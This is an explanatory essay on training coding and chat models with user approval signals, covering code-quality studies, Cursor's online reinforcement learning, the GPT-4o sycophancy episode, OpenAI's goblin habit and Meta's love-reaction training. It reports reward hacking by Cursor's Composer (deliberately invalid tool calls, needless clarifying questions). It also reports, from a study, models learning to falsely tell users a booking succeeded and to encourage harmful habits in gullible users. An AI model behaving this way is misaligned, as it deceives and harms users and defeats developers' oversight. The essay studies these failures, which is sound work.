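Ben Allal, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SantaCoder*, tested whether popular repositories make better training data. They trained a model with 1.1 billion parameters on 268 gigabytes of Python, Java and JavaScript code. They trained another on only the files from repositories with at least 5 stars, which removed about 69 percent of the data. The filtered model did worse on every benchmark in all three languages. The share of programming problems it solved at least once in 100 attempts was 3 to 6 percentage points lower. When filling in a missing line, it reproduced the exact line in 54 percent of cases instead of 64 in Java, 57 instead of 61 in JavaScript, and 37 instead of 42 in Python.

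The smaller dataset probably explains part of the drop. Both models trained on 118 billion tokens in total, so the filtered one saw each file more often. But it fell behind early in training, when repetition should have mattered little, and Ben Allal and colleagues conclude that the filter also lowered data quality. This may be because selecting by stars favours certain kinds of project and removes much of the variety. More than 40 percent of the files had no stars.

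The experiment is old and its models were tiny by current standards, but developers still use the filter. *daVinci-LLM*, for example, sets a 10-star minimum.

People can also buy GitHub stars. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) reports about 6.0 million suspected fake stars and 18,617 repositories with fake-star campaigns in public activity records from July 2019 to December 2024. The researchers looked for accounts that starred a single repository and then did almost nothing else, and for groups of accounts that repeatedly starred the same repositories within a short time. When they tested the method on a known malware campaign, it detected 81 percent of the repositories involved.

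Sellers usually offer stars in batches of 50 or 100, so the smallest purchase is enough to get a repository past a 5-star or 10-star filter. Most of the fake stars promoted short-lived repositories containing malware. One of these had 111 stars, at least 109 of them suspected fakes, and its code stole cryptocurrency. Many such repositories soon disappear from GitHub, but a developer who copied them earlier may still have them.

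### Accepted suggestions

Accepting a suggestion is a judgement about a particular piece of code. Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit, and the programmer presses the Tab key to accept it. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* how the company trains the model on these decisions. In their simplified version, the model earns

- 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts
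- −0.25 for a suggestion that the user rejects
- 0 if it shows nothing

If the user accepts with probability p, the average reward for showing the suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

If an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75 and a rejected one earns −0.25, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is positive only when its chance of acceptance is above 25 percent. At 40 percent, the expected reward is 0.15, and at 10 percent it is −0.15. The same method works for any threshold c, with a reward of 1 − c for an accepted suggestion and −c for a rejected one. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and also depends on the size of the suggestion.

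Other products have used a separate filter to hold back weak suggestions. A 2022 analysis cited by Jackson and colleagues found that GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, scored each situation on 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. If the score was below 15 percent, Copilot showed nothing. Cursor instead trains the Tab model itself to make fewer suggestions that users will reject. The training method requires reactions to the current version of the model, so Cursor releases new versions throughout the day. Releasing a version and collecting the data for the next training step takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

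The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users accepted almost the same number of suggestions as before. If they used to accept 30 of 100 suggestions, they would now accept about 30 of 79, and rejections would fall from 70 to 49. The drop in rejections is an improvement because programmers get fewer distractions, but it is not evidence that the code they accept is more often correct.

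Correctness affects this reward only if it changes the chance of acceptance. Suppose programmers accept `isdigit()` 60 percent of the time and the correct conversion code 50 percent of the time. The average rewards are 0.35 and 0.25, so training favours `isdigit()`. A correct but unfamiliar solution that only 20 percent of programmers accept has an average reward of −0.05, so the model learns not to show it. Acceptance can filter out suggestions that are irrelevant or visibly broken, but programmers usually decide before running the code.

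### GitHub's policy on Copilot data

Since 24 April 2026, GitHub has trained its models on interactions with the Free, Pro and Pro+ versions of Copilot unless the user opts out. This data can include accepted or modified suggestions, prompts, surrounding code, file names, and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. The policy does not apply to the Business and Enterprise versions.

GitHub does not train on private repositories in storage, but it may train on private code that Copilot processes while in use. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) says that users who do not opt out give GitHub and its affiliates, including Microsoft, a licence to train on their inputs and Copilot's outputs. Opting out stops collection only from that point on. GitHub does not share the data with outside AI companies for their own training.

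GitHub first tried this with data from Microsoft employees and reports "meaningful improvements, including increased acceptance rates in multiple languages". Acceptance rate is the only measure it names. It expects the data to help its models suggest more secure code and catch bugs, but higher acceptance rates are weak evidence of either. GitHub doesn't say in either announcement whether it uses accepted suggestions as examples to imitate, as rewards, or in some other way.

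### Edits that persist

After accepting an edit, a programmer may run the code, find a fault and remove the edit. Measuring whether accepted edits stay in the code can therefore reveal errors that acceptance alone misses. Cursor measures this for Composer, its model for larger tasks, which edits files and runs commands on its own.

Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe Cursor's training cycle in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current model, converts the users' reactions into rewards and updates the model. It then tests the new version, including on its own benchmark, CursorBench, and releases it if the results are not significantly worse. The cycle takes about five hours.

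In a comparison between versions of Composer 1.5, with different users receiving different versions, Cursor reported these changes:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Model's edit persists in the codebase | +2.28 percent |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13 percent |
| Latency (response time) | −10.3 percent |

Cursor does not give the starting rates or say how long an edit had to stay in the codebase to count. If 80 percent of edits persisted before, a relative increase of 2.28 percent would raise that to about 82 percent. Most feedback arrived within an hour of the edit, so a bug that appeared a week later would not affect that round of training.

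### Two exploits and the errors that nobody reports

A model exploits its reward when it earns a higher score without doing what its developers wanted. Cursor found two exploits in Composer. Both resemble the choice built into Tab's reward, where Tab scores higher by showing nothing than by making a suggestion that users will probably reject.

One exploit involved tool calls, the commands Composer uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, and Composer learned to produce invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. If a success earns 1 and a failure earns −1, a task with a 30 percent chance of success has an average reward of −0.4, but an invalid call avoids the penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

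The other exploit involved clarifying questions. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and it received no penalty for code it did not write, so it learned to ask a question instead of attempting a risky edit. Questions are useful when a request is unclear, but the reward did not discourage unnecessary ones, and the rate of editing fell sharply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

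Jackson and colleagues argue that training on real users makes exploits easier to find. A model that cheats in a simulated task gets a higher score, but real users notice when their work has not been done. Each attempted exploit therefore "essentially becomes a bug report" that Cursor can use to improve the training system.

The argument works for these two exploits because both quickly changed something that users or Cursor could see. It fails for errors that nobody notices. If a programmer keeps the `isdigit()` edit and doesn't complain, the system counts the edit as a success. Jackson and colleagues make their claim on the condition that the reward captures what users want. Programmers want code that will also work next month, but a reward based on their reactions over a few hours cannot measure that. The tests before each release help guard against a general decline, but they can miss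 a specific error that none of them covers.

User reactions are only part of Composer's training. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes large-scale reinforcement learning in simulated coding sessions, with rewards for correct, concise code that follows good engineering practice. Monitoring also revealed unwanted behaviors in this training, such as writing long chains of reasoning in code comments.

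### How long errors persist

Errors can stay in a codebase much longer than Cursor's cycle. Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, ran automatic code checkers on the code before and after each of 302,600 commits that carried an AI tool's name. They found 484,366 new issues. About 89 percent were code smells (which make code harder to maintain), 6 percent were correctness issues, and the rest concerned security. The AI commits fixed slightly more code smells than they added, but added more correctness and security issues than they fixed.

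Of the issues that Liu and colleagues tracked, 22.7 percent were still in the latest version of the code. The share was 22.8 percent for issues more than nine months old and 21.3 percent for those less than three months old. Most of the issues that disappear may therefore do so early. If so, waiting longer would not make persistence a much better filter.

In one case, an agent called Devin added a call to the code of Firecrawl, a project with more than 98,000 stars. The call used an undefined variable and crashed whenever it ran, but the maintainer took 42 days to fix it. Cursor could complete about 200 of its five-hour cycles in that time. A code checker can find an undefined variable in seconds, without anyone running the code.

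Judging persistence as a selection signal also requires knowing how often correct code survives. If correct code survived 80 percent of the time and errors survived 22.7 percent of the time, then by Feng and colleagues' formula, training on the surviving code would work as long as less than about 78 percent of the original code was wrong. But programmers also replace correct code when they change a feature or reorganise a file. If correct code survived only 30 percent of the time, the limit would be about 57 percent, little better than with no filter.

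Even comparisons of overall survival can change with the method of analysis. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, analysed 854,139 lines of code in 88 ways. Code from agents that work under human supervision, mostly GitHub Copilot, lasted longer than human code in more of the analyses than chance would explain. People changed Devin's code sooner than human code in 15 of 22 comparisons across repositories, but in only 3 after the researchers accounted for lines in the same repository often changing together.

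### Merged changes as training targets

Many projects also require approval before code becomes part of the program. A contributor proposes a set of changes, called a pull request, and someone with authority over the project merges or rejects it. *SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025) used merged changes as the target for reinforcement learning.

SWE-RL drew on GitHub activity from January 2015 to August 2024, which yielded 24 million merged pull requests, or about 11 million after filtering. Training used pull requests that fixed a reported bug. The model received the bug report and the relevant files, then wrote its own fix. The reward was −1 if the output had the wrong format, and otherwise a score from 0 to 1 for how closely its text matched the merged change. Computing the reward didn't require running the code, so the method was practical for projects whose tests are slow or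 hard to set up.

The measure comes from a Python text-comparison tool, which divides twice the number of matching characters by the total length of the two texts. Suppose a project merged this line:

`if age < 18:`

Suppose the merged line is `if age < 18:`. A model that writes `if age > 18:` has reversed the condition, but 11 of the 12 characters match, so the line scores 22/24, or 0.92. The line `if not age >= 18:` is equivalent to the merged line but scores only 22/29, or 0.76. If the merged change contains a bug, the model gets the highest reward for reproducing it.

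The method still produced a model that solved 41 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports with tests that check whether a fix works. That was the best reported result at the time for a model with fewer than 100 billion parameters. Merged changes must therefore carry a good deal of information about correctness. However, some of the model's success came from testing, since the researchers generated 500 fixes per problem and ran additional tests to help choose one.

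The dataset ends before coding agents began to open pull requests in large numbers. It excludes pull requests from automated accounts, identified by terms such as "[bot]", but this filter would miss an agent working through a person's account. A developer who repeated the method with newer data would reward models for matching changes that other models had written.

### How projects review AI-written changes

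The value of a merge as a signal depends on how carefully people decide. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, followed pull requests from five agents and from human programmers, all opened between December 2024 and July 2025. His counts give these merge rates, next to the share of merged changes that may have had to be undone within 90 days:

| Author | Merged | Possible revert |
|---|---|---|
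| OpenAI Codex | 83 percent | 6.1 percent |
| Human | 76 percent | 11.5 percent |
| Cursor | 65 percent | 11.4 percent |
| Claude Code | 59 percent | 10.5 percent |
| Devin | 54 percent | 14.5 percent |
| GitHub Copilot | 43 percent | 12.5 percent |

The last column is a rough measure because Kraishan counted a revert whenever a later commit to the most heavily changed file had a message that suggested undoing something, possibly a different change. The human and agent pull requests also came partly from different repositories. Much stronger versions have since replaced these agents.

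Code can be rejected for reasons other than its quality. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) cites research in which only 35.7 percent of rejected agent pull requests were clear failures by the agent. In other cases, someone had already solved the same problem.

In repositories with both agent and human authors, agَents' pull requests were reviewed about as often as humans'. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found no recorded review for 29 percent of agent pull requests and 35 percent of human ones in these repositories, compared with 61 percent of agent pull requests overall. Their counts also show that a human reviewer took part in about 30 percent of the agents' pull requests and 31 percent of the humans'.

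The content of the reviews differed more. About a quarter of the human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, compared with fewer than 2 percent on humans' pull requests. The category for ordinary human review included brief remarks such as "thanks", so the data do not measure how closely people read the code.

Other evidence on review is mixed. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that the only person to examine an agent's pull request is usually the one who asked the agent to write it. That person is in a similar position to an asker on Stack Overflow, who judges an answer against the problem at hand. But *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8 percent more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. The extra rounds could mean closer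 attention or more mistakes to fix.

Reviewers seem to overlook duplication in particular. In *More Code, Less Reuse*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared each new function in a pull request with the project's existing functions. The closest match had an average similarity score of 0.287 for agents and 0.153 for humans. Yet reviewers of Python projects expressed less anger and disgust about agents' pull requests than about humans'. The duplication result comes from a single repository, so other projects may differ.

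A bug in a duplicated function gives the next model two examples to learn from, and a programmer who fixes one copy may miss the other. Model developers often remove near-identical files before training, which slightly improved the models in the SantaCoder experiments. This filtering is less likely to catch functions that do the same job with different code.

### Bugs found after merging

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues searched for pull requests that fixed a problem introduced by an earlier one. They checked a sample by hand and used a language model to judge the rest. Within 30 days, 4.5 percent of agents' merged changes had received such a fix. In repositories with both agent and human authors, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes as for humans', with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.10 to 2.39. The agent that wrote the original change also wrote about 70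 percent of the fixes.

In a later and longer study, *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, Xia and Miller (2026) tracked code in 182 repositories from May 2025 to May 2026. Overall, people and agents changed or removed AI-written lines about as often as human-written ones, but they made corrective changes, such as bug fixes, to AI-written lines at a 46 percent higher rate. This is another reason not to rely on how long code lasts as a measure of correctness, since two groups of code can last equally long but differ in how many bugs people find.

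Xia and Miller also found that AI-written code needed more maintenance in projects that merged more changes without review. Each increase of 10 percentage points in the share of unreviewed merges was associated with about 6 percent more maintenance. Review may prevent some of these problems, but projects that skip it probably differ in other ways too.

The size of the gap in bug fixes is uncertain. When Rahman and colleagues applied Xia and Miller's approach to their own data, the result for bug fixes depended on how they classified each commit's purpose. Keyword rules matched human judgements poorly, while language models matched them about as well as two people's judgements matched each other.

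All these measures count only bugs that someone found. The 95.5 percent of agents' merged changes that received no fix within 30 days include correct code, code that nobody used and code whose bugs had not yet appeared. A developer who trains on merged changes needs another check to tell these apart.

### Passed tests

The `isdigit()` code would fail a test that includes "-5", even if every user had accepted it. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 50 papers and recommends test results as the main reward wherever the code can run. It treats human preference and similarity to existing code as substitutes or additions. One system it describes adds a preference reward only after the code has passed its tests, so preference cannot offset a failed test.

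Tests are less useful for errors that do not change the result. A call to an outdated function passes if the installed library version still supports it. Some libraries issue a warning when a program makes such a call, and a project can set its tests to fail on these warnings. Without that setting, outdated and current calls both pass. Insecure code can also pass every test of the program's intended behavior.

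A test also loses value if a model has already seen the answer, because the model can pass from memory without being able to solve a similar problem. According to Cursor's technical report, OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified after finding evidence that leading models could reproduce the reference fixes from memory.

### Errors that reach later models

The memorised fixes also show that later models can reproduce committed code almost unchanged. Those fixes were good, but a model could reproduce a merged bug in the same way.

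Outdated calls are a likely case, and Xia and Miller list them among the problems that earlier research has raised about AI-generated code. A library's old function starts out more common than its replacement because years of existing code use it. Suppose a training set contains 900 uses of an old function and 100 of its replacement. If programmers then write 500 new uses and always choose the replacement, the old function's share falls from 90 to 60 percent. If they instead accept 500 suggestions from a model that copies the existing proportions, 450 of them use the old function and its share stays at 90 percent. This can happen even if no one prefers the old function, as long as people accept code that works.

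The studies of merged code do not show how often models trained on that code reproduce its errors. Liu and colleagues, Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, and Xia and Miller all followed problems within repositories, but none of them trained a model on the code. To test this, researchers could choose a recognisable bug that an AI tool had introduced into many repositories. They could then train one model on a corpus containing the bug and another on the same corpus with the bug corrected, and compare how often each model writes it.

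## What happened when chat models were trained on user approval

A few developers of chat products have published what happened to their models after training on outputs that users favoured or that scored well on a designed reward.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the updated model as noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI considered the problem clear, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy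 in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement about the update.

OpenAI trains its chat models on several rewards, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. For this update it added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT. It also made changes involving fresher data and memory, the feature that lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations. In an early assessment, OpenAI said the changes together had weakened its primary reward, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". It thought the thumbs data had probably amplified the shift, since users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

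Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but together such changes could still favour flattery. In an invented example, the total reward for a candid answer starts 0.4 higher than the reward for a flattering one. One change cuts this lead by 0.3 and another by 0.2. Training still favours the candid answer after either change alone, but after both it favours the flattering answer by 0.1. OpenAI's two statements do not compare the model with a version trained without the thumbs data, so readers cannot tell from them how much of the sycophancy came from that data.

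The system prompt may also have contributed. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the prompt, and that it included the instruction to "match the user's vibe". But OpenAI withdrew the model even after changing the prompt, which suggests that the training was also a cause.

Before the release, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the update to some users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The users who tried it seemed to like it. Results from OpenAI's standard tests also generally looked good, though none of the tests it required before a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive reactions from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

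The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the problem. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, choices between pairs of answers, and usage, and the update had been trained partly to earn more approval. A model that had learned to flatter people would do well in both the training and the test.

OpenAI had relied on user approval before this update. In *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, the blogger ziyunli quotes a Wall Street Journal report that GPT-4o was trained on users' choices between pairs of answers, which ChatGPT showed them millions of times a day. Early versions trained heavily on these choices were popular but improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning. Some employees warned that overusing the choices could make the model unsafe. The report suggests that approval can rise a lot without a matching gain in correctness, although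 users may also have valued things the tests did not measure.

The update supports the prediction that selection can spread a fault that people like. Because it was a single update, it does not show that such a fault grows when each model is trained on the previous model's outputs.

### Goblins in several generations of models

In its first statement, OpenAI had promised to let users choose among personalities for ChatGPT. It released new ones with GPT-5 in August 2025, and Dataconomy's *GPT-5 debuts with new ChatGPT personalities to curb sycophancy* (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying that all of them met its internal standard for sycophancy. One of them, Nerdy, later showed a different fault.

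OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the fault to the end of 2025. Users had complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly familiar in conversation, so OpenAI checked the model for verbal habits. A safety researcher who had noticed the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for them to be included in the check. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175 percent since the launch of GPT-5.1, and its use of "gremlin" by 52 percent, but this did not seem especially alarming at the time.

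The increase was larger with GPT-5.4. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. Nerdy's system prompt included an instruction to use playful language, which explained part of the difference.

OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same tasks that did not. The reward for the Nerdy style tended to favour outputs with these words in 76.2 percent of the audited datasets. This percentage does not measure how strong the preference was within each dataset.

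OpenAI had designed that reward to encourage a playful style. It did not come from user votes, so the case is not evidence that people prefer answers that mention goblins. The case is relevant here because of how the habit spread.

OpenAI applied the reward only when the model was using the Nerdy prompt, but the model also mentioned the creatures more often without that prompt, and the increase was nearly proportional. For instance, if mentions had tripled from 1 to 3 percent of Nerdy answers, they might also have tripled from 0.1 to 0.3 percent of other answers. The formula for repeated selection doesn't include this kind of spillover.

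The habit could also spread to later models, because OpenAI reuses some of the outputs its models write during reinforcement learning as examples for supervised fine-tuning. The reward had made goblins more common in those outputs, so some of the examples mentioned them, and models trained on these examples became even more likely to mention goblins. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become verbal habits, while most mentions of frogs were relevant.

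GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. This is good evidence that a habit favoured by a reward can outlast the product feature the reward was meant for. It is less clear how much of the habit came from the reused examples. GPT-5.5 began training before OpenAI had found the cause, so the faulty reward may also have affected it directly. OpenAI reports no comparison with a model trained without those examples.

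### Training on "love" reactions

Neither of OpenAI's accounts isolates the effect of user approval. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) comes closer because it compares three versions of a Meta chat model that differed only in how much weight their training gave to user approval.

Users of the Meta AI chatbot give a heart, called a love reaction, to only about one message in 1,000. The researchers chose this signal partly because people who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot a week or two later. An increase of 10 percentage points in the share of messages with hearts was associated with 8 percent higher odds of staying, compared with 5 percent for thumbs-up clicks. These are correlations, so the hearts may come from people who already liked the chatbot.

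Han and colleagues trained a preference model to predict whether a message would receive a heart, using a million messages, a tenth of which had one. Given one message with a heart and one without, the model would rank the one with the heart higher about 85 percent of the time. They also compared the model's average score for each of ten earlier versions of the chatbot with the change in love reactions when users had tried that version. The correlation was 0.95, out of a maximum of 1.

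They then used this score as one of three rewards. All three versions gave a weight of 0.7 to helpfulness and 0.3 to safety, while the weight on love was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. During training the model wrote four candidate answers at a time and learned from the selected one, much like the process that Ferbach and colleagues modelled with K = 4. Finally, real users were randomly assigned to the three versions, with at least a million prompts for each:

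| Measure | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Love reactions per million responses, approximately | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe responses on safety tests | 11.4 percent | 12.8 percent | 12.7 percent |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72 percent | 2.0 percent | 2.8 percent |

The 28 percent gain in love reactions is well established, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 19 to 37 percent. The interval for the smaller gain runs from about 1 to 19 percent.

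The helpfulness score comes from a preference model trained on the choices of expert annotators. Han and colleagues describe the drop from 1.53 to 1.28 as 16 percent, but only differences between such scores have a clear meaning. Under the formula behind the preference-model penalty, if two answers differ by 0.25, annotators would be expected to choose the higher-scoring one about 56 percent of the time, so the average loss was modest.

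The increase in goodbyes came from exploiting the preference model. People often give a heart as they end a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have one. The preference model learned to associate goodbyes with hearts, and the chat model learned to say goodbye. The version with the highest weight on love sometimes ended conversations for no reason, and when one user kept typing gibberish, it kept saying goodbye. Both versions trained for love also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version without it. Cursor's Composer, by contrast, had asked too many.

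Love reactions carried little information about correctness. Users sometimes gave them to factual answers that seemed right, but the preference model was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones. Han and colleagues therefore thought the preference model was useful mainly for tone, and the most visible change in the chat model was that it became more cheerful. Love reactions rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The results for the three versions do not include factual accuracy, so they do not show whether errors became more common.

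### Users whose approval is easy to win

An average over a million prompts can hide what happens to a small group of users. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied this problem with simulated users. The main model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which is small by current standards and had already been through safety training.

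In each round, the model talked to users played by a second language model, which also rated the first model's replies. For the next round, the researchers trained the model to write more replies like those in the highest-rated conversations and fewer like those in the lowest-rated ones. This is a full product-log loop, but with simulated users.

In one setting, a user asked for help with a booking, but the booking tool returned an error that only the model could see. Users tended to rate the model poorly when it admitted the error. Over several rounds, the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of making it. In another setting, users described a harmful habit such as gambling or smoking and gave high ratings to replies that encouraged it, so the model learned to encourage it. Similar problems appeared with Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

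Williams and colleagues reduced the share of users who rewarded such encouragement, because it is unrealistic to assume that everyone would. Even when only 2 percent did, the model learned to recognise those users from their background information and encouraged their habits, while it gave nearly everyone else appropriate advice. The profiles of the 2 percent implied that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, but the result held when the researchers removed those hints.

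Harmful encouragement given to only a few users would look like a small improvement in an A/B test. If it raised the approval rate among 2 percent of users from 40 to 90 percent and changed nothing for anyone else, overall approval would rise by one percentage point. Standard tests may also miss the problem. In the experiment where these users made up 2 percent of the total, the model scored no differently from the original on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

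The experiment shows that a model trained this way can learn to identify users who reward bad answers, if such users exist and the model can distinguish them from others. It does not show how many real users behave this way, because the researchers instructed the simulated users to do so. They did not test the method on real people, partly for ethical reasons.

### What developers changed, and how well it worked

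The simplest remedy is to give approval less weight. At a weight of 0.1, Han and colleagues saw about a third of the gain in love reactions, a much smaller loss of helpfulness and none of the repeated goodbyes, though "bye" was still nearly three times as common as in the version without the love reward. They suggest, but did not test, that it might work better to give the love reward only to answers whose helpfulness score is already high.

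To reduce sycophancy in GPT-5, OpenAI scored answers for it and used the score as a reward in training. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports sycophancy scores on a fixed set of test messages, where lower is better. The most recent version of GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's main model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040. In early A/B tests with real traffic, the main model gave sycophantic answers 69 percent less often to free users and 75 percent less often to paying users.

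This is the best evidence that any of the remedies worked, and the result on real traffic is more convincing than the one on test messages. But GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways, and OpenAI does not say whether the measurements used the same scoring method as the reward. If they did, the model could have learned to score well with replies that users would still find sycophantic.

User approval still had some influence on GPT-5. A router chooses which of GPT-5's models answers each request, and OpenAI continuously trains it on signals that include users' preferences and measured correctness. After the launch, OpenAI made the model "warmer and friendlier" because users had found it too formal. OpenAI said internal tests showed no increase in sycophancy, according to the announcement quoted in *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on its community forum.

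For conversations with people in distress, OpenAI relied on expert judgement instead. According to its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card*, OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts on an October 2025 update, which led to 65 to 80 percent fewer responses that fell short of its standards. A response can fail such a standard even if the user liked it.

Sycophancy also persists in Anthropic's model, Claude. In figures published in 2026 and quoted by Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, Anthropic reported sycophantic behaviour in 38 percent of conversations about spirituality and 25 percent of those about relationships, which it described as exceptions. The figures do not show whether training on approval caused the behaviour.

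There is less evidence for using longer-term feedback. In its first statement, OpenAI promised to weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily, but the improvement it reports for GPT-5 followed training on the sycophancy score. Han and colleagues explain that slow signals are hard to use because whether someone returns next week depends on many things besides a particular answer, so it is difficult to tell which answers to reward.

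OpenAI also changed its release rules, adding tests for sycophancy and promising to block a launch over concerns about behaviour even when the A/B results look good. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a critical commentary, objects that OpenAI tests for particular failures after they occur and so may miss the next one. The goblin habit supports this objection to some extent, since users and employees complained about it before any routine test detected it. OpenAI says the investigation gave it new tools for auditing its models' behaviour.

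To stop its models mentioning goblins, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the faulty reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. Mentions in GPT-5.4's reasoning model fell once the personality was gone. This drop does not show whether the other two measures worked, and OpenAI's account gives no figures for models trained after these changes. GPT-5.5 was already in training, so OpenAI had to rely on an instruction in Codex. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which forbids talk of goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless they are clearly relevant.

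A fault is easier to filter out when it is a particular word. Williams and colleagues had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data, which often helped but did not reliably solve the problem. In the booking task, the filter stopped the model from learning to falsely claim success. The model instead learned to discourage users from booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination, and the filter often failed to remove these conversations.

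Mixing in public safety data did not fix the problem either. Williams and colleagues raised its share to as much as 75 percent of the training set, and the model still encouraged harmful habits, even though its scores on the public tests improved. In the earlier calculations, a similar share of human data kept a popular error rare. The results may differ because those calculations assumed human answers to the same questions, while the safety data probably included few conversations like the ones in which the simulated users rewarded bad advice.

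## How much model output has entered question-and-answer and code corpora

OpenAI could trace the goblins because it knew which of its training examples its own models had written, but a developer who downloads Stack Overflow or GitHub has no such record. People rarely label the model output they publish, and they often edit it first. A programmer might paste an answer whole, correct a line of it, or ask a model to tidy up her own draft. Any estimate of contamination therefore depends on how the method treats text written partly by a person and partly by a model.

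### Estimating a share without labels

Researchers can train a classifier on known human and model text and run it over the corpus. Suppose it flags a fraction s of model text and a fraction f of human text. If model output makes up a share π of the corpus, the classifier flags a share

q = πs + (1 − π)f, which gives π = (q − f) / (s − f)

A classifier that flags 80 percent of model text and 2 percent of human text will flag 5.9 percent of a corpus that contains 5 percent model output. Correcting for those two rates recovers the true 5 percent. But people wrote about a third of the flagged text, so a classifier that estimates the total well can still be a poor basis for removing a particular post.

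The estimate also depends on s and f, which researchers measure on test examples that may not resemble the corpus. If editing lowers s to 50 percent and the researchers still assume 80, they report 3.1 percent instead of 5. The value of f can vary greatly between groups of writers. Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues ran seven detectors on English-test essays by non-native speakers (*GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, 2023). On average, the detectors classified 61 percent of the essays as AI-generated.

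Another method looks for changes in vocabulary. Language models overuse certain words, so researchers compare the current frequency of those words with the frequency predicted from the earlier trend. They don't have to classify individual texts, but the rise in a word's frequency does not equal the share of model text. Suppose people use "crucial" in 1 percent of their answers, and its frequency rises by 14 percent, to 1.14 percent of all answers. If models use the word in 10 percent of their answers, model output makes up about 1.6 percent of the total. If they use it in only 3 percent, model output makes up 7 percent. People may also pick up the word from reading model output, in which case the method counts some human writing as model output.

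### Model vocabulary on 170 Stack Exchange sites

Fengming Liu's *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange* (2026) covers 3.8 million answers posted on 170 sites between January 2019 and March 2024. Liu left out Stack Overflow because it would have dominated the averages. Before reading any Stack Exchange text, Liu fixed a list of 56 words, including "delve", "crucial", "ensure" and "tapestry". The words came from earlier studies, largely of scientific writing.

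From the second quarter of 2023, the words were about 14 percent more common than their trend from 2019 to 2022 predicted. To see how large a rise ordinary drift could cause, Liu built 1,000 control lists by replacing each word with a random one of similar frequency. The largest rise among the control lists was about 7 percent. Other ways of fitting the trend gave rises of 10 to 21 percent for the original words, always larger than the rise for any control list.

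A general shift towards formal writing is a less likely explanation. With all sites weighted equally, formal words outside the list, such as "however" and "significant", ended 3 to 6 percent below trend. With larger sites given more weight, connectives such as "however" rose by up to 10 percent, which weakens this evidence.

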